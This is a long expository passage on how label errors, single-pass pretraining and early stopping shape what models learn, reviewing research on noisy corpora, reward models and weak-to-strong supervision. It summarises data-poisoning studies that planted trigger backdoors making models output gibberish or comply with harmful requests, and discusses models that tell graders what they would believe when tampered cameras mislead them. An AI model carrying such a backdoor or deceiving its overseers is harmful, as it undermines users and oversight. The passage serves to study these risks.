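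Comparing checkpoints on the same audited examples is more precise than the standard error of each score suggests, because the difference depends only on examples that one checkpoint gets right and the other gets wrong. If these make up 5 percent of the examples, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points with 100 labels and 0.7 points with 1,000.

The developer can improve on this by auditing images on which an early and a late checkpoint disagree, which can be found without labels. Suppose the two disagree on 5 percent of a large collection, and the developer audits 100 of those images at random. The early checkpoint is right on 70, the late one on 25, and neither on the remaining 5. The early checkpoint's estimated advantage over the whole collection is 5 percent of 45 points, or 2.25 points, with a standard error of about 0.4. A random sample from the whole collection would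 need roughly 3,000 labels for the same precision. Auditing only disagreements can't reveal errors that both checkpoints have learned, so it makes sense to audit some random examples too.

The auditors also need to apply the designer's definition of a correct label. Hiring more people from the same source as the original annotators may only reproduce their shared mistakes. A second group of workers with the same instructions would probably also answer "man" for the CIFAR-100 pictures of a man holding a flatfish. Auditors who know that the intended answer is "flatfish" would count "man" as an error, so a checkpoint that had learned to give that answer would score lower.

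## Pretraining in a single pass over the data

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge corpus of text. Developers usually have so much text that the model trains on most of it about once, so it has little chance to memorize wrong labels through repetition the way the image classifiers did.

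### Learning from fresh examples

When training lasts many epochs, the model fits a fixed list of examples and can lower its loss by memorizing the wrong labels among them. In single-pass training, every batch is a new sample from the same source, so its gradient is, on average, the gradient of the expected loss over everything the source might produce. The model therefore moves toward the source's distribution, including errors in their usual proportions, rather than toward one particular set of labels.

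Suppose a question has two possible answers, and 30 percent of the documents that answer it give the wrong one at random. If the model gives the right answer probability *q*, its expected cross-entropy loss is

L(*q*) = −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*)

The slope of this function is −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), which is zero at *q* = 0.7, where the expected loss is 0.61. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 99 percent would have an expected loss of 1.39, because its loss would be large on every document that disagreed. The best possible prediction therefore ranks the two answers correctly but gives the right one too low a probability. A program that always outputs the model's most likely answer would be right every time, while one that samples from the model's probabilities would be wrong 30 percent of the time.

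Early stopping can't correct this. The model starts near *q* = 0.5 and climbs toward 0.7, so an earlier checkpoint assigns the right answer an even lower probability. A developer who knows the error rate could correct the probability afterward, since (*q* − 0.3)/(1 − 0.6) maps 0.7 to 1.

Real language models seem to come close to this kind of prediction. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that cross-entropy pushes a pretrained model toward calibration, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 70 percent are right about 70 percent of the time. If a model gave too much probability to a group of responses, scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss, so training should not settle there. They cite OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. But pretraining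 calibrates a model to its corpus, so if the corpus is wrong 30 percent of the time on some question, a model that matches it will be underconfident in the correct answer.

A single wrong example still affects the model briefly. Suppose the model estimates *q* with a running average, *q* ← *q* + η(*y* − *q*), where *y* is 1 for a document with the right answer and 0 for one with the wrong answer. With η = 0.01 and *q* = 0.7, one wrong document lowers *q* by 0.007. After 100 more documents, 37 percent of that shift remains, and after 500, less than 1 percent does. A large network can store individual examples, so the effect could last longer there, but training in a single pass doesn't reinforce it by repeating the document.

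Most of the stopping rules described earlier give no useful signal in a single pass. The program computes the loss on each fresh batch before updating the model on it, so this loss is already a validation loss, and the training and validation errors do not diverge. Label Wave needs predictions from successive epochs, but a single pass is only one epoch. With random errors and fresh examples, the training error approaches the share of wrong labels from above, so the rule based on a known error rate would end training only when the model has nothing left to learn.

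### Systematic errors in a single pass

If annotators label every cat on a lead as a dog, the prediction that best fits the labels for such a cat is "dog" with probability 1. If they mislabel only 60 percent of these cats as dogs, it is "dog" with probability 0.6, which still ranks the wrong class first. Training on more data from the same source brings the model closer to these wrong predictions.

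A difference in learning speed can remain, though, because the linear model's learning rate λ is an average over all examples and doesn't require any example to appear twice. In the example of cats on leads, where λ was 0.2 for the error, the model would still label cats on leads correctly until about *t* = 8, so a developer could stop training before then.

But at that point the model also hasn't learned anything else with a small λ. For example, the same images might contain features with a λ of 0.05 that identify unusual breeds.

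| Time | Main structure learned | Lead error learned | Unusual breeds learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 45% | 14% |
| 8 | 100% | 80% | 33% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

If training stops at *t* = 8, the model still gets cats on leads right but misses two thirds of what it could have learned about unusual breeds. Training for many epochs involves the same tradeoff, but the model also memorizes random errors in the later epochs, which gives the developer another reason to stop. A single pass over fresh data removes that reason, and the model still learns rare but correct structure late in the run.

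Stopping pretraining early can increase a model's errors on facts with no pattern behind them, such as people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent wrong. The proof uses this share to estimate how many facts are missing from the data. It also assumes that the training data contain no errors, so errors in the corpus would probably raise the model's error rate further. Stopping early leaves more facts unseen. A fact that the full corpus mentions three times on average has a 5 percent chance of not appearing at all, but a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the first third of the run.

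### Random text in the corpus

Experiments with nonsense text agree with the argument about random errors. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on OpenWebText, about 8 billion tokens of web text. They added sequences of random tokens, which made up 1, 5 or 20 percent of the training data, to imitate the gibberish that web crawlers pick up from decoding errors and broken sites. They measured the loss on clean text.

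The noise did little damage. The loss on clean text was 0.2 percent higher with 5 percent noise and about 1 percent higher with 20 percent noise, partly because the noisy runs included fewer steps on real text. The loss kept falling as training continued, so stopping early would have given a worse model. A version with 774 million parameters behaved similarly. After 100,000 steps, its loss was 2.83 with 5 percent noise and 2.82 without noise.

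These runs made about 20 to 25 passes over the data rather than one, since they trained for 300,000 steps at 655,360 tokens per step. The repetition probably mattered little because the model could not have memorized the noise. At the 5 percent setting, there were about 420 million random tokens, each containing up to 15.6 bits. Storing them all would take around 53 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits in a standard parameter. The loss on the noise also fell very slowly during training.

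The team also tried patterned noise, in which token IDs clustered around a single value. The model learned this noise more easily than ordinary random noise, and its loss on clean text was lower. However, when the researchers froze the model and trained a linear classifier on its features, average accuracy on four text-classification tasks was 69.78 percent, compared with 71.16 percent for the model trained on clean text. The difference disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier, so it is unclear whether this noise harms the model.

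Noise had larger effects in a setting that was probably closer to a single pass. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion parameters on about 1.6 billion tokens from C4, a much larger web corpus, and replaced some of the training sequences with random tokens. They tested it on LAMBADA, which requires predicting the last word of a passage. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose from 113.7 without noise to 141.8 with 10 percent noise and 159.7 with 15 percent.

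The last figure corresponds to a rise of about 7 percent in the loss. That is far more than Ru and colleagues found, though the run was much shorter and the test was different. Every run had the same number of steps, so a model trained with 15 percent noise saw 15 percent less real text. Missing text may not be the whole cause, because a model can also use some of its computation on the noise. Guo and colleagues found that, as training went on, a smaller model made more use of earlier random tokens when it processed later ones.

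Their remedy is to train the model briefly, before pretraining, on artificial sequences from randomly initialized recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence one token at a time). This took only 65 million tokens for the larger model and lowered its perplexity at 15 percent noise from 159.7 to 94.2. Perplexity also fell without noise, from 113.7 to 76.5, which means much of the gain has little to do with errors.

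Random text is an easy kind of error in one respect, because it looks like nothing else in the corpus. The model can learn to continue gibberish with more gibberish and still continue ordinary text normally. Ru and colleagues assume in their theory that clean text and noise never share the same opening. But a wrong answer to a question follows the same words as the right one, so the model has to divide its probability between them.

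### Contradictory answers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied how models divide that probability. This single-author preprint measures which answers trained models prefer, not how fast they learn them. Krestnikov generated 5,000 math problems and included each one in the corpus twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random, so a step that should read 2x + 15 might read 2x + 11. In the other, every incorrect solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

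The measure is the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(false*ᵢ*)]

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced for that problem. Since half the solutions in the corpus are correct, a model that reproduces the training frequencies scores 50 percent, and a higher score means that the model favors correct solutions. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0 percent against random errors and 48.8 percent against the consistent false rule. The second score fell below 50 percent mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. On problems whose solutions had equal length, the score was 49.3 percent.

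So the model did not systematically assign a higher probability to the truth than to a consistent falsehood that appeared equally often. Krestnikov got a similar result with Wikipedia paragraphs after replacing names consistently, turning every "France" into "Japan". When false solutions outnumbered correct ones, the model usually assigned the false solution the higher probability. The smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, did so in 72 percent of the pairs when 60 percent of the corpus followed the false rule, and in 90 percent when 80 percent did.

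The result for random errors is more surprising, because the best possible prediction for this source would score 50 percent, and the model did 9 points better. The model might learn which mistakes the generator makes more slowly than it learns correct algebra, and it can't give those mistakes their full half of the probability until it has learned them. Testing for this learning-speed gap would require checkpoints from throughout the run, but the shares come from the end of training. The paper tracks only a cruder measure over time, the share of pairs in which the correct solution is more likely than one sampled error. In one run with random errors, this was 90.4 percent at step 3,000, 86.4 percent at step 4,000 and 87.8 percent at step 5,000. With only 500 pairs, these changes are too small to establish a decline.

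Smaller models trained on this corpus did not show the preference. The share was 18.6 percent at 3.5 million parameters, 31.6 percent at 12 million and 44.1 percent at 26 million. These models did not necessarily favor errors, since small models spread probability over many wrong strings even when their training data contain none.

Krestnikov withdrew three claims from an earlier version of the paper because it had compared the correct solution with only a single wrong one. The same kind of comparison could mislead readers of other studies. Suppose half the training solutions are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten wrong ones. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives 50 percent probability to the correct solution and 5 percent to each wrong one, so the correct solution is more probable in every such comparison even if the model has no bias toward the truth. When Krestnikov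 increased the number of false rules from one to two, the share of comparisons in which the correct solution was more probable rose from 47 to 79 percent, while its share of the total probability stayed at about 48 percent.

This undermined the claim in the title, that models prefer truth because a consistent system of answers is easier to compress. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the study and no longer as a measured cause. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that the preference exists at every model size and that models actively favor consistent errors.

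Splitting the errors into many forms helps in practice, because a program that always picks the most likely next token tends to output the correct solution if no single error is nearly as common. When it picked tokens this way, the 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8 percent of test problems after training on random errors and 35.5 percent after training on the consistent false rule.

The small-model results don't come from a single pass either. The paper doesn't give the number of passes, but the length of the run implies about 22 if the texts were about as long as those in a larger corpus of 500,000 texts that Krestnikov also used. Models trained on the larger corpus covered only 0.44 epochs and were then tested on problems that were not in the training data. The table shows the correct solution's share in these runs, for problems whose solutions had equal length.

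| Errors in the corpus | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One consistent false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Choice of error depends on one visible digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

For the errors in the third row, the wrong answer to a multiplication is the right answer plus an offset from a table of ten. The last digit of one number in the problem selects the offset, so a model can learn which mistake to expect. Krestnikov also tested an equally deterministic rule that used all the numbers in the problem to select the offset. None of the models learned this rule, and the share stayed between 53 and 56 percent, as with random errors. A regular error thus seems to behave like a systematic one only if the model can learn the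 regularity.

The scores below 50 percent may reflect weaker arithmetic rather than a preference for falsehood. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still held 65.1 percent against the specific wrong answer that the rule selected. The low share came from probability on other wrong answers, and a model that was worse at arithmetic would show the same pattern. The comparison can't separate the two explanations because the corpora contained different problems.

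The other results also have exceptions. A GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters scored only 51.2 percent against random errors, so the preference for correct solutions may depend on the larger models' architecture, a newer design called Qwen3. When one consistent false rule altered only the first multiplication in each solution, a model with 86 million parameters still favored the correct solution, at 55.6 percent. Consistency alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will favor an error as much as the truth.

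### Repetition within a single pass

A model can train on the same text many times in a single pass over a corpus, because many web pages contain copied text. Training on a passage that appears on 500 sites is much like training on one copy for 500 epochs. Developers also deliberately repeat small collections of high-quality text. If a copied or repeated passage contains an error, the model may memorize the error, as the image classifiers did, even though it trains on most of the corpus only once.

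False claims can also recur in different words, so a popular misconception might appear in thousands of documents even if the model trains on each document only once. Kalai and colleagues note that pretrained models may replicate factual errors in their training data, and that later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Poisoning experiments give an idea of how many documents it takes for a model to learn an error. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. These tokens were different in each document, so a model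 could not succeed by memorizing a single document and had to learn the general rule that gibberish follows the trigger.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035 percent for the smallest model. At every size, the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicates noticeably degraded text.

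The linear model suggests why the count matters more than the share. How much of a feature the model has learned by time *t* depends only on λ*t*, where λ = *p s*² for a feature of frequency *p* and strength *s*. In a single pass with fixed step and batch sizes, *t* is proportional to *n*, the number of examples seen so far. Therefore

λ*t* ∝ *p n s*²

and *p n* is simply the number of examples with the feature that the model has seen. Making the corpus 20 times larger divides *p* by 20 and multiplies *n* by 20, which leaves the product unchanged. The formula ignores differences between large and small networks, so it is only a rough explanation of the experiment.

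It also applies only when no other examples contradict the error. The trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean text, so more clean text doesn't teach the model a different response to it. But a misconception about a common topic competes with documents that state the truth. In that case, the count affects how soon the model learns both claims, and their relative frequency determines how it eventually divides probability between them, as in the 70 percent example and in Krestnikov's corpora.

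Stopping early could in principle prevent this kind of attack. If 500 poisoned documents are spread evenly through a training run, the model has seen about 100 of them after a fifth of the run, and 100 were too few for the attack to work in the experiments. With 250 documents, the model would reach 100 after two fifths of the run. But the developer would have to give up the rest of the training. The developer would also have to know that the documents were there, since results on an ordinary validation set would look normal.

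More clean training may offer some protection instead. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, across poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5 percent. When the team continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the attack slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they had too few runs to explain why.

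The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in one epoch of fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that had already learned to follow instructions. The poisoned examples taught it to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Adding more harmless examples had little effect on the attack's success.

### Reward models and the one-epoch limit

Developers have often trained reward models for only one epoch, even though fine-tuning datasets are small enough to use for many. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and it learns from pairs of answers in which a human rater has marked the better one. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, for a single epoch because further epochs quickly overfitted the data and worsened the validation loss. Meta gave a similar reason for training Llama 2's reward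 models for one epoch in 2023.

The InstructGPT team also had hidden repetition in its data. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so an answer could appear in up to eight pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within one epoch because it trained on the same answers repeatedly. The team solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch, so that each answer contributed to only one update.

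A one-epoch limit is a simple form of early stopping, and for random rating errors its effect follows from the 70 percent example. A reward model usually turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the first answer is better:

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

Suppose raters who should always prefer answer A choose B by mistake 30 percent of the time. The best prediction for the probability that a rater chooses A is then 0.7, which corresponds to a score difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With 10 percent errors, the difference would be about 2.2. Random errors therefore shrink the differences between scores but don't change the order of the answers, as long as the reward model doesn't memorize individual pairs.

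If raters share a mistake, such as preferring longer answers regardless of quality, it appears in many different pairs during the reward model's first epoch, so stopping after that epoch can't prevent the model from learning it. In some experiments, strong models trained on a weaker model's labels started to get worse before the first epoch ended.

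## Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

When a small model labels data for a larger one, nearly all of its errors are systematic. Its label depends only on the input, so it repeats its mistakes when given the same input and often makes similar mistakes on similar inputs. The larger model can learn those mistakes, but it may also have learned enough in pretraining to do better than the small model. Training the larger model on these labels therefore directly tests whether it learns the intended task before it learns the systematic errors.

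### Predicting the supervisor

Researchers first became interested in such pairs because humans may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record. If someone tampers with the cameras, the footage can look fine while something terrible happens, and the model may have information about the real events that the footage doesn't show. ARC, which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

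Suppose people train this model to answer questions about the scene and grade its answers by what they see on the screen. When the footage is accurate, a model that answers truthfully gets good grades, and so does a model that predicts what a human viewer would say (researchers call this a human simulator). When the cameras mislead the graders, only the human simulator gets full marks. The graders' errors are systematic, and training to the end favors a model that has learned them. Early stopping could help only if the model learned to answer truthfully first.

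### The 2023 experiment

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this problem with a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct labels for half of a dataset, then used it to label the other half. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels and treated the resulting accuracy as the ceiling.

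Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent and the ceiling model 90 percent, the student has recovered 15 of 30 points, or 50 percent of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of the gap. In this example, recovering 10 percent of the gap means gaining three percentage points of accuracy.

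The models were pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The team tried many pairings on three kinds of task: 22 public language datasets converted into yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and reward modeling with OpenAI's own ChatGPT data.

| Task | Epochs | Share of the gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning |
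|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 2 | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | 5 | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Reward modeling | 1 | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, so they did not simply copy the labels. But they fell well short of the ceiling, most of all on reward modeling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots.

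### A rise and fall within one epoch

The student's true accuracy usually rose throughout training when the supervisor and student were close in size, but when the gap was large, it often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes, as the linear model did with cats on leads.

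To measure the damage, Burns and colleagues found the checkpoint that scored best on correct test labels. On reward modeling, this checkpoint typically recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap than the final checkpoint. On the language tasks, it recovered 15 points more than the final checkpoint and 10 points more than the one that agreed best with held-out weak labels. Stopping based on weak labels therefore captured only about a third of the possible gain, because those labels contain the same errors as the training labels. The best checkpoint's lead is probably slightly overstated, since the team picked it using noisy test scores.

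Burns and colleagues call this use of correct labels "cheating" and don't offer it as a method. They had correct labels only because humans can already do these tasks. If humans were supervising a model on questions they could not judge, nobody could supply those labels. The rule is useful as a diagnosis because it shows that ordinary training produced a better model partway through and then made it worse. In less extreme cases, such as a cheap model labelling product listings for a larger one, a small set of audited labels could be enough to apply the rule.

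### Why larger students copied fewer errors

The team also measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer on test questions. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the student must have shared some of the supervisor's errors. If the supervisor is right on 70 percent of the questions and the student agrees with it on 85 percent, they share wrong answers on at least 15 percent of the questions, which is half of the supervisor's errors.

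Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues say they made this comparison without early stopping, but their settings for the language tasks include early stopping based on the weak labels. Stopping this way favors checkpoints that agree with the supervisor, so it can't be the reason larger students agreed less.

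This finding and the fall in accuracy during training, which was worst when the student was much larger than its supervisor, can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The fall is measured between checkpoints from one run, while the agreement figures compare different students after training. In an invented example, a supervisor answers 70 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and every student agrees with it on 95 percent of those.

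| Student | Supervisor's errors that the student shares | Student's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small, end of training | 80% | 72.5% |
| Large, best checkpoint | 40% | 84.5% |
| Large, end of training | 60% | 78.5% |

The large student learns many of its supervisor's errors late in training and loses 6 points of accuracy, but it still makes fewer of those errors than the small student and does better on the task. Its accuracy can fall further because its best checkpoint is so much better than its supervisor.

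A small student lacks much of the same knowledge as its supervisor, so it would make some of the same mistakes even if it were trained on correct labels. Part of the reason larger students share fewer of the supervisor's errors may therefore be that they are more capable, rather than that they learn the errors more slowly. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models struggle to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is scarce. They also point out that with unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels fully should imitate its supervisor perfectly, so this protection might not last in a much longer training run.

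The errors harmed the students' internal features less than their answers. On a subset of the language tasks, the team compared full fine-tuning with fitting only a linear output layer to the model's features. With correct labels, the linear layer alone averaged 72 percent accuracy and full fine-tuning averaged 82 percent. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels and then fitting a linear layer with correct ones gave 78 percent, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the features. In the earlier experiment with graph networks, by contrast, a network suited to the errors lost much of the structure that the correct task required.

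### Errors that are easier to imitate

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied how easily the student could imitate the errors in its labels. In one set of tests, the supervisors and the student were linear classifiers that used a mid-sized model's features for a collection of science questions. The supervisors saw only some of the features, while the student saw all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor's answers exactly. The student barely improved on its supervisor. When the team instead flipped correct answers at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

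They then combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that saw 300 features. The student filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, ending up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips.

A further test on language tasks kept the error rate of a real weak model but changed which labels were wrong. With the weak model's own errors, the student often improved for a while before it began to overfit. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, it overfit much sooner. A network can learn this pattern quickly because the mislabeled examples share a simple cue, their length. With random errors, the student's accuracy often kept improving throughout the run. The time available to stop training at a good point therefore depended heavily on the kind of error, even at the same error rate.

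In the most extreme version, the team made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to every question stating whether the supervisor thought the proposed answer was correct. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent. Early stopping would probably have helped little here, since a model that can read the supervisor's judgment in the question needs to learn almost nothing to repeat it.

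This last result matters for the worry about human simulators. The students in the main experiments had not been pretrained to imitate small language models, but large models learn from vast amounts of human writing, mistakes included. Human errors may therefore be much easier for large models to predict than the supervisors' errors were for the students. Burns and colleagues list this as one of the main differences between their experiment and the problem it is meant to model, and acknowledge that it may make their results too optimistic.

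Another difference is that the students may have seen human discussions of many of the tasks during pretraining, which would make the right answers easier to bring out. To check this, the team had AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervise models pretrained on images without category labels. The students still recovered 58 and 42 percent of the gap. A student can therefore beat its supervisor without having seen correct answers beforehand, though seeing them may well help.

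### Holding the student to its own answers

Burns and colleagues also tried to prevent the student from learning the errors late in training. They changed the loss so that it rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's. For each example, the label that the student trains on becomes a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

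The student's own answer is its current prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. Over the first fifth of the run, the weight α rises from zero to its full value, which is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the supervisor assigns a statement a 30 percent chance of being correct and the student assigns it 80 percent. Ordinary training would pull the student toward 30 percent. With α at 0.75 and the student's answer rounded up to 1, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5 percent, so training makes the student slightly more confident in its answer. With α at 0.5, the target is 65 percent, so training still pulls the student toward the supervisor's answer, but less far.

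The idea resembles early-learning regularization, which keeps a network's predictions close to the ones it made early in training. But an image classifier that starts from random weights has to learn something from the labels before its predictions are worth keeping, while a pretrained student may answer many questions correctly from the start.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. For pairs with a large difference in size, it also reduced the advantage of using correct labels rather than weak ones to decide when to stop, from 15 percentage points of the gap to about 5. With this loss, the student shared fewer of its supervisor's errors.

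The method did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small. It sets the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which makes sense only for tasks with a few categories whose approximate proportions are known. It also gave no clear benefit when the question contained the supervisor's verdict, recovering an average of 4.6 percent of the gap, with an uncertainty of about 11 points. Most other common remedies the team tried, including dropout, stronger weight decay and averaging the parameters over time, brought no significant improvement.

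### Theories of the early gain

The 2023 experiment used models from the GPT-4 family, which is now several generations old. Researchers have since tried to work out when a student should outperform its supervisor, and whether it has to stop training early to do so. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts existing explanations by the advantage they attribute to the student: more capacity, stronger regularization, or early stopping.

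*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves a theorem in which early stopping produces the gain. Each artificial example contains two patches of signal and one of random noise. Some signals are easy, like a dog's face, and others are hard, like its tail. The supervisor is a linear network that can use only easy signals. The student is a two-layer convolutional network that can learn both kinds.

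When an example shows both a face and a tail, the supervisor labels it correctly because of the face, and the student can learn from such examples what a tail means. When an example shows only hard signals, such as a tail, the supervisor guesses, and about half of its labels are wrong. Early in training, the effects of these right and wrong labels on the student roughly cancel, so the student learns mainly from the correctly labelled examples that show both kinds of signal.

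The theorem guarantees that, with enough data, the student at some early step predicts the true label of every training example, including those the supervisor got wrong. Its error on new examples is then close to zero. The main assumptions are that easy signals are stronger or more frequent than hard ones, that mixed examples are common enough compared with hard-only ones, and that the noise has many dimensions. Training must also start from very small random values and proceed in small steps.

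In one of the paper's simulations, the supervisor's accuracy was 85.1 percent. A student trained on 20,000 examples reached nearly 100 percent accuracy, then declined with further training. Oh and colleagues found that the student's final accuracy was often near or below the supervisor's, but they did not prove that this must happen. They suspect that the influence of the correctly labelled examples fades, as it does in other networks, and that the mislabelled hard-only examples then dominate training.

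In the theorem's setting, wrong labels never outnumber right ones, even among the hard-only examples, so the theorem doesn't cover a supervisor that consistently gives the wrong answer to one kind of question. A student trained by such a supervisor might never go through a stage where it gets those questions right.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) measures how large the gain can be in a simpler model, building on a 2025 analysis by Medvedev and colleagues. Both networks have a fixed random first layer and train only their output weights. The supervisor is narrow and fits the correct function as well as its width allows. The student is infinitely wide and learns from unlimited supervisor labels, so it never reuses an example. It learns each pattern in those labels at a rate set by the pattern's eigenvalue,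 as in the earlier analysis of fast and slow directions.

The supervisor's errors are systematic here, but many of them are complicated patterns with small eigenvalues. If the inputs have 100 dimensions, a quadratic pattern takes roughly 100 times as long to learn as a linear one. A student that stops between those two times has learned the simple part of the labels, which is mostly correct, and little of the rest. A student that never stops reproduces its supervisor exactly. Systematic errors can therefore be slow to learn if their pattern is more complicated than the correct structure.

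Oliveira and Paquette also prove a limit on the gain. If the correct function has size one and the supervisor's squared error is *e*, no stopping time can bring the student's error below *e*². A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could train a student with an error as low as 0.01, but if the supervisor's error is 0.9, the student's can't fall below 0.81. Early stopping removes errors that the supervisor added, but it can't supply much of what the supervisor never learned. When the correct function has both simple and complicated parts, the gain may be even smaller, because each part needs a different stopping time. The proofs apply to formulas that approximate the networks' errors. The formulas closely match the paper's simulations, but it is an assumption that the results also hold for real networks.

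Some students do well without stopping early. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, analyzed a linear student that could copy its supervisor exactly and fitted every weak label. Although the supervisor was barely better than guessing, the student's error on new inputs approached zero with enough weakly labelled examples, because its features emphasized the correct direction more than the supervisor's did.

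This is consistent with the result for unlimited data, because Wu and Sahai's student has far more features than examples and so can match every training label without matching the supervisor on new inputs. Similarly, when Oh and colleagues used less data in their simulation, a student trained to the end still beat its supervisor with 2,000 examples, but not with 75. In their test on altered MNIST digits, the student was 1.4 points behind its supervisor with 500 examples, 2.4 points ahead with 1,000, and 0.7 points ahead with 2,500. The results varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, so they are weak evidence that early stopping matters most when the student has enough data to learn its supervisor's errors.

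Other recent theories begin with a pretrained student. In the simulations of *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), well-pretrained students quickly overtook their supervisors, then slowly drifted back toward the supervisor's error level as training continued. Poorly pretrained students did not overtake their supervisors at any stopping point. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers a different reason to stop early, to preserve features that the student learned in pretraining and needs for other tasks.

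### Filtering the labels on newer models

Work on newer models has focused on removing bad labels before the student learns them. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage method on math problems. In the first stage, the supervisor writes ten solutions to each problem, and the method keeps a problem only if enough of the solutions reach the same answer. The student trains on what remains. In the second stage, the trained student answers the discarded problems, the method filters those answers in the same way, and the original strong model trains on the two sets combined.

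The second stage exists because strict filtering removes hard problems along with wrong answers. As the threshold rose, the average difficulty of the remaining MATH problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.79 to 4.31 percent.

| Supervisor and student | Test | Gap recovered, ordinary training | After stage one | After stage two |
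|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | GSM8K | 7.19% | 98.56% | 120.50% |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | MATH | 36.17% | 112.77% | 121.28% |
| Deepseek, 7B and 67B | GSM8K | 51.39% | 83.33% | 90.04% |
| Deepseek, 7B and 67B | MATH | 65.85% | 119.51% | 126.83% |

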